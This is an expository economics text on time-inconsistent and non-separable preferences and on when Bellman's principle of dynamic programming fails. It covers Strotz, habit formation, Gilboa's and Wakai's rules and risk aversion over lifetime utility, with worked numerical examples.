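# Time-inconsistency of non-time-separable preferences and the failure of Bellman's principle

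## Plans, later preferences and Bellman's principle

A person's preferences are time-inconsistent when the plan she ranks best today is no longer the one she ranks best tomorrow, although nothing unforeseen has happened in between. Strotz (1955) gave the problem its modern form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, for people who discount the future at an uneven rate, and much of the later literature concerns such discounting. Inconsistency can also arise from preferences that do not value consumption by adding up a separate utility for each date, and many preferences in economics, finance and decision theory are of this kind. A person may care how smooth the whole path is, or dislike risk in the lifetime total, or judge an investment by the variance of its final value. If she applies such a preference afresh at each date to whatever still lies ahead, she may come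 to prefer a different plan even though she discounts at a constant rate, or not at all.

Dynamic programming, the standard method for problems with many successive decisions, works backward from the last decision. It relies on the assumption that at every stage of a best plan, the rest of the plan is itself best for the situation reached. Bellman (1954) named this assumption the principle of optimality in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*. Time-inconsistent preferences violate the principle, and the method can then return a plan that is not best at the start and that no sensible procedure would produce. Some non-separable preferences do not cause this problem, so non-separability alone cannot explain it.

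### Streams, trees and rankings

A consumption stream is a list of what a person consumes at each date. With three dates and no risk, it is (c₁, c₂, c₃). With risk, the stream becomes a tree. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, draw a tree in which an asset has two possible returns after date 1 and two more after date 2. Consumption then takes one value at date 1, one of two at date 2 and one of four at date 3, so seven numbers describe the whole plan. A node of the tree is a date together with the outcomes of all chance events up to that date, and only one path leads to it. The continuation of a plan at a node is the part of the plan from that node on, along every branch still possible. A decision tree also has points where the person's choice, rather than chance, determines the branch.

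Textbook consumer theory needs only one ranking of the things a person might consume, but here she needs one for every node. Let U₁ be a utility function that represents her ranking at date 1, and U₂ one that represents her ranking at some node of date 2. Logically, U₂ need not be related to U₁, so the modeller has to say where U₂ comes from. A common answer is to apply the date-1 formula again to what remains.

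### Why discounted utility obeys the principle

Bellman's worry was size. Ten options at each of ten stages make ten billion possible sequences, and comparing them all is hopeless. Bellman pointed out that nobody needs the full sequence in order to act: it is enough to have a rule that gives the next decision from the current state, meaning the quantities that describe the system at that moment. His principle turns this into mathematics. Let f_N(p) be the best result obtainable from state p with N stages to go, and let T_k(p) be the state to which decision k leads. Then

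f_N(p) = max over k of f_(N−1)(T_k(p)).

Bellman presented the principle as intuitive and immediately used it. It is hard to doubt for the problems he formulated first, in which he maximised a function of the final state or, under uncertainty, its expected value. A person who cares only about that value has the same objective at every stage. Consumption is less simple, because the person has already received some of the utility before making the later decisions.

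The standard model of consumption over time is exponentially discounted utility. Over three dates it is

U₁ = u(c₁) + βu(c₂) + β²u(c₃),

where u gives the utility of consumption at a single date and β, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At date 2 the same person maximises U₂ = u(c₂) + βu(c₃). Collect the last two terms of U₁ and it becomes

U₁ = u(c₁) + β(u(c₂) + βu(c₃)) = u(c₁) + βU₂.

Two features of this line do all the work. The past enters as an added constant: once she has consumed c₁, the number u(c₁) is the same whatever she does next, so it cannot affect which continuation comes out ahead. And the remaining sum is the date-2 objective times β, a positive factor, which leaves the order of the continuations alone. So whatever maximises U₂ also maximises U₁ given c₁. If she starts with a stock w that neither grows nor decays, she can therefore solve the end first and write

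V₂(w₂) = max over c₂ of u(c₂) + βu(w₂ − c₂),

V₁(w) = max over c₁ of u(c₁) + βV₂(w − c₁).

The line for V₁ is a Bellman equation: today's best value in terms of today's choice and tomorrow's best value.

Suppose a consumer has 21 units to divide over three dates, with β = ½ and u(c) = √c. The weights on the dates are 1, ½ and ¼. With square-root utility, the best division gives each date an amount proportional to the square of its weight, so she plans to consume 16, 4 and 1, which is worth 4 + 1 + ¼ = 5.25. Working backward gives the same value. The best use of w₂ at date 2 is worth √(1.25w₂), so the best use of w at date 1 is worth √(1.3125w), which is 5.25 when w = 21. At date 2, 5 units remain and the weights on the two remaining dates are 1 and ½, so she divides the 5 units into 4 and 1, as planned.

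Risk changes little so long as she maximises expected utility. Suppose she reaches a date-2 node that had probability π. Seen from date 1, expected utility is a constant plus βπ times her expected utility at that node. The constant now includes the terms for the branches that chance did not take, as well as u(c₁). This separation works because expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by their probabilities. If she instead applies a curved function to the lifetime total before taking the expectation, then in general neither past consumption nor the factor βπ separates out.

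### What time consistency requires

Take two plans that agree everywhere except in their continuation from some later node. Call the two continuations x and y, and let h stand for everything the plans share. The person's rankings are time-consistent if, for all such plans,

At the earlier date, (h, x) is at least as good as (h, y) if and only if x is at least as good as y at the later node.

Kubler and colleagues, following a 1985 paper by Johnsen and Donaldson, define consistency using only the implication from the earlier ranking to the later one. For their three-date tree they then use the converse, that a plan at least as good as another at both date-2 nodes is also at least as good at date 1. Requiring both directions ensures that ties in the two rankings match, which is convenient in proofs. The node must have positive probability because a person who maximises expected utility at date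 1 is indifferent to what happens at a node she is certain never to reach.

Time consistency implies Bellman's principle. Suppose a plan is best at date 1, but at some node it reaches, the person strictly prefers another continuation that she could carry out from there. By time consistency, the original plan with that continuation swapped in was strictly better at date 1, so the original plan was not best. Ni, Si and Zhang (2020), in *Handle Time-Inconsistent Optimal Control via Fictitious Game*, use "time consistency" to mean the property Bellman described.

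Time consistency is a joint property of preferences and the set of plans to which a person applies them, a point Kubler and colleagues illustrate with an admittedly trivial case. If every available stream is a scaled copy of one fixed stream, any family of rankings in which more is better will agree, even if the rankings would conflict over other streams. A formula that is inconsistent in general therefore need not lead every person who uses it to revise her plan.

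### Separability, disagreement and method

Non-separability, disagreement between rankings and failure of dynamic programming are easily confused. A ranking at one date is non-separable if no sum of single-date terms represents it. Disagreement arises between the rankings held at two different dates. Dynamic programming fails when a Bellman equation with a particular choice of state gives the wrong result.

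*Time consistency and stationarity*, by the philosopher Schwarz, gives an example of preferences that are time-consistent but not time-separable. A person likes a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Whether she wants wine on day 10 depends on whether she has it on day 9, so no sum of daily utilities represents her ranking. Yet she need not disagree with her later self. On day 1 she wants no wine on day 10 if she drinks on day 9, and on day 10, having drunk the day before, she still wants none. A Bellman equation for planning her drinking will go wrong if its only state variable is the number of bottles in the cellar, because that number doesn't show whether she drank yesterday. The equation works once yesterday's glass is added to the state, so the error came from an incomplete description of her situation rather than from inconsistent preferences.

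The general version of Strotz's model lets utility at one moment depend on past and future consumption in any way. The later objective still covers the whole time horizon, with past consumption fixed at its actual values. Strotz showed that under exponential discounting this later objective is a positive multiple of the earlier one, so the person keeps to the original plan.

His better-known finding is that plans can change even when the ranking is perfectly separable. Suppose a person weights the utility of each date by λ(d), where d is the date's distance from the present, and adds up the results. Past consumption still drops out as a constant, but her later utility from the remaining dates need no longer be a positive multiple of her earlier one. In 1956 she compares 1957 with 1958, which are one and two years away; in 1957 the same two years are now and one year away, and the ratio of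 their weights may have changed. Strotz proved that she will confirm her plan at every later date only if this ratio never changes, which requires exponential discounting, λ(d) = kᵈ. Suppose she has a stock of 24, square-root utility, and weights of 1 for the present and ½ for each of the next two dates. Her best plan is 16, 4, 4. At date 2 she has 8 units left, but the weights on the two remaining dates are now 1 and ½, and the best division is 6.4 and 1.6. Her plan changes because the weights depend on distance from the present. If they were attached to calendar dates, so that dates 2 and 3 counted equally whenever she looked, she would keep to 4 and 4. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, gives the general condition that the weight a person at date t puts on date s must have the form σ(s)/σ(t), for some function σ of the calendar date.

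This person uses the same formula at every date (now counts 1, the next date ½, and so on), a property economists call time invariance. She comes to disagree with herself because she carries that formula forward unchanged. A third property, stationarity, means that in a single date's ranking, delaying two rewards by the same amount does not reverse the choice between them. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, a paper on social preferences, reports that stationarity and invariance together imply consistency, but that the converse does not hold.

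*Time Consistency* (Halevy 2015) reports experiments that distinguish the three properties using choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. At least half of the subjects chose consistently. About half of the others had stationary preferences, so their formula must have changed between sessions, and a bias toward the present cannot explain their inconsistency. Because the subjects chose between single dated rewards, the results give little evidence about how people rank whole streams.

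Control theorists draw a similar distinction between causes. In their survey *Who Are I*, He and Zhou (2021) trace inconsistency either to objectives that vary with the date or state at which a person evaluates them, or to objectives that are non-linear in an expected value. Ni and colleagues explain the second cause. Expected utility can be calculated stage by stage over a decision tree because averaging the conditional averages gives the overall average, but no such rule holds once a non-linear function is applied between the two rounds of averaging. An investor who dislikes variance can therefore revise her plan even if she discounts at a constant rate or cares only about one final date.

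### Forward-looking evaluation and history independence

The wine drinker stayed consistent by taking yesterday into account, which many models rule out. Under forward-looking evaluation, a person at a node ranks continuations by what they still contain. She ignores what she has already consumed and what would have happened on chance branches that did not occur. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, calls this consequentialism, the usual term in the literature on choice under uncertainty. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* instead uses the term for judging an act solely by the consequences it may induce.

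History independence is a condition on the date-1 ranking alone. Let h and h′ be any two pasts, again including the branches not taken, after which the same continuations x and y are available. History independence holds if x and y are always ranked the same way after h as after h′. Anyone who wants both time consistency and forward-looking evaluation has to accept it.

1. By time consistency, (h, x) is at least as good as (h, y) at date 1 exactly when x is at least as good as y after h.
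2. By forward-looking evaluation, x is at least as good as y after h exactly when it is so after h′.
3. By time consistency again, x is at least as good as y after h′ exactly when (h′, x) is at least as good as (h′, y) at date 1.

Together, the lines imply that the date-1 ranking of x and y is the same with h as with h′. The wine drinker's preferences violate this condition, since a glass yesterday reverses her ranking of "wine" and "no wine". If she ignores yesterday's glass, she must use the same ranking whether or not she drank it, which will contradict her day-1 ranking for one of the two pasts.

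A person with a history-dependent ranking at date 1 therefore has to give something up, and theorists disagree about what. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* describes the two positions for preferences over gambles. Machina derives later preferences from the original ones by conditioning on risks the person has already borne, even those that came to nothing. Her choices before and after then always coincide, but she has to take account of gambles that are over. Karni and Safra let the person use the same function at both moments, and ask when she would still carry out her plan. Their assumption is simpler to apply and closer to how most applied models work, but it allows inconsistency.

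History independence is a weaker condition than separability. Consider U₁ = c₁(1 + c₂ + c₃), with c₁ positive. How much c₁ the person would give up for a little more c₂ depends on c₃, so no sum of single-date terms represents the ranking. But for any c₁ she ranks the continuations by c₂ + c₃, so if she maximises c₂ + c₃ at date 2, she will follow her original plan. Similarly, under risk, expected utility preferences are consistent, but consistency alone does not imply expected utility, a result Chew and Epstein (1989) credit to Johnsen and Donaldson. Roughly, preferences are consistent if and only if each earlier utility function can be written as an increasing function of the later one, given the consumption in between.

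### Three ways to choose when the rankings disagree

The person with 24 units and weights 1, ½, ½ now has a practical problem, and the literature describes three ways of dealing with it.

With precommitted choice, which Kubler and colleagues call resolute, she settles on 16, 4, 4 at date 1 and carries it out, although at date 2 she would rather not. She may need help keeping to the plan. Strotz thought Christmas savings clubs with poor rates of return provided such help, and he admitted taking his own salary in twelve instalments when nine would have earned him interest. With naive choice, she is what Strotz called a "spendthrift". She makes the same plan and consumes 16, but then reconsiders and consumes 6.4 of the remaining 8.

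With sophisticated choice she foresees the revision. Whatever she leaves for date 2, she knows she will then divide it 80 to 20, and not equally as she would now like. A remainder of w₂ is therefore worth only ½(√(0.8w₂) + √(0.2w₂)), or about 0.671√w₂, by her present lights. Maximising √c₁ + 0.671√(24 − c₁) gives c₁ = 16.55. In this example she saves a little less than the naive person, because part of what she saves will go where she does not want it. (With logarithmic utility the two would behave identically.)

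| Way of choosing | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Value by the date-1 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 16.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.000 |
| Naive | 16.00 | 6.40 | 1.60 | 5.897 |
| Sophisticated | 16.55 | 5.96 | 1.49 | 5.899 |
| Ordinary Bellman equation | 18.29 | 4.57 | 1.14 | 5.880 |

The last row shows the result if she uses the usual Bellman equation anyway, solving date 2 by its own ranking and then maximising √c₁ + ½V₂. This halves date 3's weight twice, once inside V₂ and once outside, so the equation solves the problem of a different person, with weights 1, ½, ¼. The result is worse than the other three by the date-1 ranking. Strotz made a similar mistake. For the sophisticated planner, he replaced the true weights with exponential ones that decline at the same rate as the true weights do at the present moment. The last row is a rough discrete counterpart of that substitution.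 Tyson reports that Pollak showed in 1968 that the analysis was defective, and that a long debate followed about the right solution.

The prevailing answer treats the person at each date as a separate player in a game. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) follow this approach in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*. A plan is sophisticated if the self at each date gains nothing by departing from it, given what the later selves will do. In continuous time, an extended form of Bellman's equation characterises such plans. There may be more than one, as Ekeland and Lazrak found in a model of economic growth. In that case foresight does not determine what the person will do, because that depends on which plan her successive selves expect one another to follow.

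Precommitment ranks highest in the table by construction, because the last column uses the date-1 ranking. At date 2, the person prefers 6.4 and 1.6 to the 4 and 4 she committed to, by 3.16 to 3.00. He and Zhou conclude that no type is superior by a uniform standard, and that foresight does not guarantee doing better. They cite O'Donoghue and Rabin, who studied how a present-biased person decides when to collect an immediate reward. The sophisticated person expects her later selves to give in early, so she sees little point in waiting and takes the reward too soon. She ends up with less long-run utility than the naive person, who waits because she wrongly expects to keep waiting.

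## Utility that depends on earlier consumption: variation and habits

Suppose a wine drinker wants a glass today only if she had none yesterday. Economists usually model this dependence by assuming either that a person cares about the change in consumption from one date to the next, or that her past consumption builds up a habit that alters what she enjoys now. In both models, even without risk, past consumption affects her tastes as well as how much she has left to spend.

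### Dinners on three weekends

Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 37 students whether they would rather have dinner at a fancy French restaurant this weekend or next, eating at home on the other weekends of a three-week period. Of these, 84% chose next weekend. When he added a lobster dinner on the third weekend to both options, 57% chose the French dinner this weekend. At least 15 of the 37 must have switched because of a dinner that was the same in both options.

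No sum of single-date utilities can represent the choices of those students. Let uₜ(F) and uₜ(H) be the utility of the French dinner and of a dinner at home on weekend t. Someone who waits in the first question has

u₁(H) + u₂(F) > u₁(F) + u₂(H).

The third weekend adds the same utility to both options, whether the student spends it at home or eating lobster, so anyone who waits in the first question must also wait in the second. This remains true with discounting or a different utility function for each weekend.

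Loewenstein explained the pattern by the pleasure of anticipation. A person expecting lobster on the third weekend enjoys the prospect more in week 2 than in week 1. Extra pleasure is worth more when there is little of it, so the French dinner adds more in week 1. Without the lobster, the first two weeks are much alike, so it is better to delay the French dinner and look forward to it. He also doubted that the independence condition belongs in choices over time. Under uncertainty, only one possible outcome will occur, so a payoff that both options share in another outcome can seem irrelevant, whereas a person lives through all three weekends.

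The students' choices violate separability but do not by themselves violate time consistency. Their ranking of the first two weekends depends on a meal still to come, which a person who looks only forward can take into account at every date. The choices do not violate history independence either, because the two questions did not vary the past.

### Counting the changes

Gilboa (1989), in *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, considered a payoff that is either high (H) or low (L) at each of four dates. A person who weights the dates equally but dislikes change might be indifferent between (H, H, L, L) and (L, L, H, H), and prefer both to (H, L, H, L) and (L, H, L, H). A firm that has to reorganise whenever it changes its output could have such preferences. A sum of dated utilities cannot represent these preferences either. The first two plans together contain one H and one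 L at every date, as do the last two, so any such sum gives both pairs the same combined total and cannot rank both of the first two plans above both of the last two.

Gilboa kept a weaker form of independence. Suppose two plans have the same consumption over a block of consecutive dates. Replacing that block in both plans with another shared block must leave their ranking alone, provided that the plans also agree at the dates just before and just after it. The proviso ensures that the new block brings the same changes into both plans. Together with some standard conditions, this leads to the rule

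V = Σᵢ (pᵢuᵢ + δᵢ|uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁|),

where uᵢ is utility at date i, pᵢ is the weight of that date, and δᵢ is the weight on the absolute change since the date before (with δ₁ = 0). The person is averse to variation exactly when δ₂, δ₃ and so on are negative. There is a limit to how averse she can be. An extra unit of utility at date i can enlarge the change on either side of it by one unit, so pᵢ must be at least |δᵢ| + |δᵢ₊₁|, or she would sometimes prefer less to more.

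Let utility equal consumption, with every pᵢ = 1 and δ₂ = δ₃ = −½. The value of a plan is then total consumption minus half the sum of the absolute changes in consumption. The person consumes 10 at date 1 and can then have either 9 at date 2 and 6 at date 3, or 6 at date 2 and 9.5 at date 3.

| Continuation after 10 | Value at date 1 | Value at date 2, date 1 forgotten | Value at date 2, date 1 remembered |
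|---|---|---|---|
| 9, then 6 | 25 − ½(1 + 3) = 23 | 15 − ½(3) = 13.5 | 15 − ½(1 + 3) = 13 |
| 6, then 9.5 | 25.5 − ½(4 + 3.5) = 21.75 | 15.5 − ½(3.5) = 13.75 | 15.5 − ½(4 + 3.5) = 11.75 |

At date 1 she plans to consume 9 and then 6, largely because a drop from 10 to 6 would lower her utility by 2. If at date 2 she applies the formula only to the two remaining dates, it no longer counts that drop, and she switches to 6 and 9.5. If she remembers the 10 she consumed at date 1, each continuation is worth exactly 10 less than the whole plan was then, so she keeps to her plan.

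Forgetting earlier consumption can leave her worse off. Suppose that at date 1 she could also have chosen to consume 7.5 at every date, for a utility of 22.5. If she is naive, she turns this down in the hope of 23 and ends up with 21.75. If she is sophisticated, she foresees the switch and takes the steady 7.5. She can get 23 only if she commits to her plan or keeps counting the drop from 10.

Her date-1 ranking of the two continuations depends on how much she consumes first: above 7.75 she prefers 9 and 6, below it 6 and 9.5. This violates history independence, but she doesn't need to remember much, since last date's consumption, k, tells her all she needs to know about the past. From date 2 on, a Bellman equation with k as a second state variable beside her remaining stock w gives the right plan:

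Vₜ(w, k) = max over c of c − ½|c − k| + Vₜ₊₁(w − c, c).

Gilboa obtained his rule as a special case of the Choquet integral, a weighted average in which each date's weight depends on how its utility ranks among the others. In the plan (10, 9, 6) the weights are ½, 1 and 1½, which gives 5 + 9 + 9 = 23. In (10, 6, 9.5) they are ½, 2 and ½. Date 2 has a weight of 2 when it is a trough. If it were a peak, its weight would be zero, because an extra unit there would enlarge the changes on both sides, which would cancel the gain.

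An aversion to change does not explain the dinner choices, however, because the majority chose the more variable plan both times. If a dinner at home scores 0, the French dinner 1 and the lobster 2, then without the lobster the majority chose to wait, and the changes in that plan, (0, 1, 0), add up to 2, against 1 for (1, 0, 0). With the lobster, they chose to eat the French dinner at once, and the changes in (1, 0, 2) add up to 3, against 2 for (0, 1, 2). Gilboa's rule therefore fits their choices only if they like change.

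*Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) tested whether people compare only neighbouring dates when they plan meals over five weekends. Museum visitors chose between a French dinner on the first weekend and one on the third. In one version of the question, they would also have lobster on the fifth. Everyone ate at home on the fourth weekend, so the lobster could not affect the choice under any rule that compares only neighbouring dates. Yet of 51 visitors, 88% chose the third weekend when there was no lobster, and 51% chose the first when there was. People seem to care about how the good meals are spread over the whole period.

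Loewenstein and Prelec therefore proposed a rule based on the whole sequence. Let T be its total utility over n dates, and let dₜ = (t/n)T − (u₁ + … + uₜ), which measures how far the utility received by date t falls short of an even spread. The value of the sequence is

T + aΣdₜ − bΣ|dₜ|,

with a positive if the person likes improvement and b positive if she likes an even spread. Taking a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the French dinner alone is worth 0.70 this weekend and 0.87 next weekend. With the lobster to follow, the figures are 2.90 and 2.80, so the preference reverses as it did among the students.

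This rule requires the person to remember much more than Gilboa's does. The even spread depends on the total, so a meal on the last weekend changes how far every earlier weekend was from the even spread. To apply her original ranking, she generally has to know the utility of each past date separately. If she instead restarts the rule over the remaining weekends, then on weekend 1 she ranks the French dinner next weekend (0.867) above a dinner 95% as good the weekend after (0.855). On weekend 2 the same two options are worth 0.85 and 0.90, so she puts dinner off.

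Loewenstein had already described such behaviour, which he called "reverse time inconsistency" because when people break their plans, it is more often to consume early. Someone who delays a pleasure to enjoy looking forward to it has the same reason to delay again when the day arrives. He mentioned children who hoard their Halloween candy until it is stale, and adults who do much the same with good wine and holidays. A restaurant booking can limit such delays because it is awkward to cancel. A person who keeps postponing may also stop believing in the new date and no longer enjoy the anticipation, which removes the reason to delay.

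### Habits, foreseen and unforeseen

In models of habit formation the past acts through a stock S, which rises with consumption and fades without it. A common version is

utility at date t = v(cₜ − Sₜ), with Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)Sₜ + γcₜ,

where v is increasing and concave, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the habit adjusts. The person enjoys only what exceeds the level she is used to. Consuming more today makes any given amount less satisfying tomorrow, and it also makes her want an additional unit more. Pollak (1970), in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, used this difference form, as did Constantinides in 1990 in work on asset prices.

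The ranking of consumption streams is no longer separable, but the Bellman equation needs only one more state variable. If savings grow by a factor R between dates, it is

Vₜ(w, S) = max over c of v(c − S) + βVₜ₊₁(R(w − c), (1 − γ)S + γc).

Once she knows w and S, nothing else about the past matters. Her problem at date 2 is the rest of the problem she solved at date 1, so she has no reason to change her plan. *Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* analyses such a person, who correctly anticipates how her habits will form and carries out her plans. Her choices can still violate stationarity, which might look like evidence of inconsistency.

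Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, applied the same reasoning to drugs, defining rationality as a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. Their consumer faces a "full price", which is the drug's market price plus the value of the later harm that today's dose does through the stock. She is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more in future. This requires a larger stock to raise the drug's marginal utility by more than it raises the full price. Becker and Murphy called this condition adjacent complementarity and credited the concept to Ryder and Heal (1973). When it is strong, a small difference in the starting stock can determine whether consumption rises for years or falls to zero.

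The addict in this model foresees all of this, so her escalating use does not prove that she has broken a plan. Showing inconsistency would require comparing what she takes with what she earlier intended to take. Becker and Murphy admitted that their notion of rationality is weak, since it allows a person to discount the future so steeply that she ignores nearly all the harm.

To be consistent, a consumer must forecast her habit correctly. Pollak's consumer does not, because she ignores how her present consumption will change her tastes, even though her past consumption has already affected them. Suppose she has 30 units, her savings double between dates, v is the logarithm, γ is ½, and she begins with no habit and does not discount. Expecting her tastes to stay the same, she plans to consume 10, 20 and 40. At date 2 she has 40 units and, unexpectedly, a habit of 5. She assumes the habit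 will stay at 5 and recalculates her plan.

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Actual lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit foreseen | 7.27 | 19.64 | 51.64 | 8.446 |
| Habit not foreseen, first plan kept | 10.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 | 8.325 |
| Habit not foreseen, plan revised | 10.00 | 21.25 | 37.50 | 8.284 |

She raises her planned consumption for date 2 because a habit of 5 offsets a quarter of the 20 units she had planned for that date, but only an eighth of the 40 planned for date 3. This makes matters worse because the extra consumption strengthens a habit that she still does not expect to grow. The person in the first row starts with lower consumption and gets the same figures when she recalculates at date 2.

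An unforeseen habit does not always lead people to change their plans. If savings earned nothing, the same consumer would plan to consume 10 at each date, and at date 2 she would still split the remaining 20 equally, whatever her habit. She would be consuming too much early on, but comparing her plans with her behaviour would not reveal it.

Between perfect foresight and none lies what economists call projection bias. A person with present stock S′ predicts that her utility with a future stock S will be

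(1 − α)u(c, S) + αu(c, S′).

With α = 0 her forecast is right, and with α = 1 she expects no change in her tastes, as in the example. Her true preferences over whole streams are consistent for any α, so she revises her plans because she is wrong about those preferences. Sophisticated choice is hard to apply to her because, to foresee a particular revision, she would have to see the mistake behind it, and then she would no longer make that mistake. She may know that she buys too much food when she shops hungry and still misjudge how much to buy each time.

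### Consistency without memory

A person who foresees her habits or counts changes stays consistent by keeping part of the past in her calculations. Wakai (2008), in *A Model of Utility Smoothing*, found a way to represent a taste for spreading that does without this. His rule compares present utility with an average of future utility. Let Vₜ₊₁ be the value of the continuation, scaled so that a constant stream is worth the utility it gives at each date. Then

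Vₜ = uₜ + g(Vₜ₊₁ − uₜ) if the future is better than the present,

Vₜ = uₜ + l(Vₜ₊₁ − uₜ) if it is worse,

where g and l lie between 0 and 1 and g is no larger than l. The person discounts a coming gain more heavily than a coming loss. If g and l are equal, the rule is ordinary discounted utility. Whatever the present utility, Vₜ rises with Vₜ₊₁, so the better continuation tomorrow is also the better one today. Earlier consumption never enters.

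The rule can reproduce the choices about dinners. Let g = 0.5 and l = 0.8 on the first weekend, let both be 0.5 on the second, and score either restaurant dinner as 1. Without the lobster, having the French dinner this weekend leaves a future worth 0, so the plan is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.20. Waiting leaves a future worth 0.5, so that plan is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the lobster, having the French dinner this weekend is worth 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, and waiting is worth 0.50. Wakai explained the waiting in the first case by noting that if all the bad outcomes lie ahead, moving one of them to today replaces a large loss with a small gain. The rule also passes the five-weekend test, because it compares the present with everything that follows, not just the next date.

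Mononen (2024), in *Dynamically Consistent Intertemporal Dual-Self Expected Utility*, proved that preferences in a large class must have Wakai's form at every date, with a g and an l for each. The paper starts from a single ranking of infinite streams at the first date. Apart from standard conditions such as continuity and a preference for more over less, it has two main assumptions. The ranking is history independent, and mixing two streams in the same proportion with a constant stream leaves their ranking unchanged, so only the pattern of departures from a smooth path matters. Mononen does not require g to be smaller than l, so a person may also like unevenness.

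The proof begins with streams that have one utility level, a, today and another, b, at every later date. Any such pair with a above b is a scaled and shifted copy of (1, 0). For example, (10, 6) is four times (1, 0) with 6 added to both entries. The assumption about mixing implies that the value scales and shifts in the same way, so the same weight on the future applies to all these pairs. Pairs with a below b are scaled and shifted copies of (0, 1), which may have a different weight. These two weights are l and g.

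History independence then extends the result to any stream. A complicated continuation can be replaced by a constant stream that the person considers equally good. Because the two remain equally good whatever she consumes today, the replacement doesn't change the value of the whole stream. Every choice then becomes one between pairs, each made up of today's consumption and a constant continuation, and the same step works at each later date.

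If she also satisfies stationarity, meaning that putting the same first item in front of two streams never reverses their ranking, g and l must be the same at every date. That rules out the first half of Loewenstein's pattern, because a single good dinner today followed by dinners at home is worth 1 − l, and the same dinner next week is worth g(1 − l), which is always less. The factors can represent a taste for waiting only if they differ between dates, as they did above. They must also be tied to calendar dates, as Strotz's weights are, if she is to keep to her plan. If 0.8 and 0.5 applied to whichever weekend was the present one, then on weekend 2 she would value the French dinner at 0.2 if she had it at once and at 0.5 if she put it off for another week, although the two were equally good under the original factors.

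Mononen also applied the result to rank-dependent rules, the Choquet integrals that include Gilboa's rule. With history independence, they all reduce to discounted utility, though the discount factor may vary from date to date. This is because the two kinds of rule change their weights at different points. Wakai's rule changes them when present utility passes the value of the future, while a Choquet rule changes them when two dates exchange ranks. Suppose future utilities are all 0 or 10, the continuation is worth 5, and today's utility rises from 4 to 6. The future changes from a gain to a loss, so under Wakai's rule its weight should change from g to l. But today's utility still ranks between the 0s and the 10s, so the Choquet weights cannot change. A rule of both kinds must therefore have g equal to l.

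Over an infinite horizon, then, even a slight penalty on changes between neighbouring dates conflicts with history independence. If there is a last date, a penalty on the change between the final two dates is still compatible with history independence. At the second-to-last date, the future consists of only one date, so the current level passes the value of the future exactly when it passes the level at the last date. If only the second change is penalized in the 10-9-6 example, the two plans are worth 23.5 and 23.75 at date 1, so the person prefers 6 followed by 9.5 from the start and sticks to it.

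These theorems do not cover every history-independent ranking. In the earlier example, c₁(1 + c₂ + c₃), the amount of later consumption the person would accept for giving up a unit of c₁ varies continuously, which no pair of fixed weights can match. Her preferences violate the assumption about mixing with constant streams.

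## Risk aversion over lifetime utility

A dislike of change and a habit both alter how a person ranks streams that carry no risk. Another family of preferences leaves those rankings alone. The person adds up discounted utilities in the usual way and departs from the standard model only when the total is uncertain, because she applies a concave function to the total before taking its expected value. Kihlstrom and Mirman laid the basis for this in 1974, when they extended the measurement of risk aversion to consumers of many goods, and later economists treated consumption at different dates as the different goods. Over three dates, the form that De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium control theory for Kihlstrom–Mirman preferences in continuous time*, study is

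U₁ = E[Φ(u(c₁) + βu(c₂) + β²u(c₃))],

where E is the expected value and Φ is increasing and concave. If Φ were a straight line, this would be ordinary expected discounted utility.

### Why put a curve on the total

In the standard model, the curvature of u determines both how much a person dislikes uneven consumption over time and how much she dislikes risk. If u is a power function with relative risk aversion γ, her elasticity of intertemporal substitution has to be 1/γ. To avoid a small proportional gamble, she would give up a fraction of her consumption equal to about γ/2 times the gamble's variance.

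Asset prices make this link hard to accept. Van den Heuvel (2008), in *Temporal Risk Aversion and Asset Prices*, calculates that a γ of 15.5 would account for the 6.2% a year by which American shares have outperformed safe assets. But a person with such a high γ also strongly dislikes consumption that rises over time. In a growing economy she would want to borrow against her higher future income, and the safe interest rate would have to be near 13% to stop her, when in fact it averaged 0.8%.

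There are also everyday reasons to separate the two attitudes. Eden (2005), in *Substitution and Risk Aversion*, imagines someone whose consumption swings between 3.5 and 2.5. She has to keep moving house or live in one that doesn't suit the rest of her budget, and the children she had because of the good years complain in the bad ones. The same person may not mind a lottery between a steady 3 and a steady 1 if she learns the result before she chooses a house and a family.

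The curve also makes her care whether good luck at one date goes with good luck at another. Suppose her utility at each of two dates is either 1 or 4, and she compares two lotteries, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gives her 1 at both dates or 4 at both. The second gives her 1 and then 4, or 4 and then 1. At each date, both lotteries offer an even chance of 1 or 4, so expected discounted utility ranks them equal. If Φ is the square root and there is no discounting, the first is worth ½√2 + ½√8 ≈ 2.12 and the second √5 ≈ 2.24. She prefers the second because the first carries the risk of a whole life at the low level. Economists call this preference correlation aversion, or temporal risk aversion. Van den Heuvel credits the definition to Richard, who showed in 1975 that a person has this preference when more consumption at one date lowers the marginal utility of consumption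 at the other.

Applied work mostly uses power functions for both u and Φ:

U₁ = E[(1/(1 − α)) (c₁^ρ + βc₂^ρ + β²c₃^ρ)^((1−α)/ρ)].

This is the CRRA-CES form, named for its constant relative risk aversion and constant elasticity of substitution. The parameter ρ, which must be below 1, controls substitution over time, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). The parameter α controls risk aversion. To see this, multiply consumption at every date by the same factor x. The sum in brackets changes by the factor x^ρ, so the whole expression changes by x^(1−α), which is how an ordinary consumer with risk aversion α values a gamble on x. If α = 1 − ρ, the outer exponent is 1 and the additive model returns. If α is larger than that, the person is correlation averse. (When ρ is negative, the sum falls as consumption rises, and the outer exponent restores the right order.)

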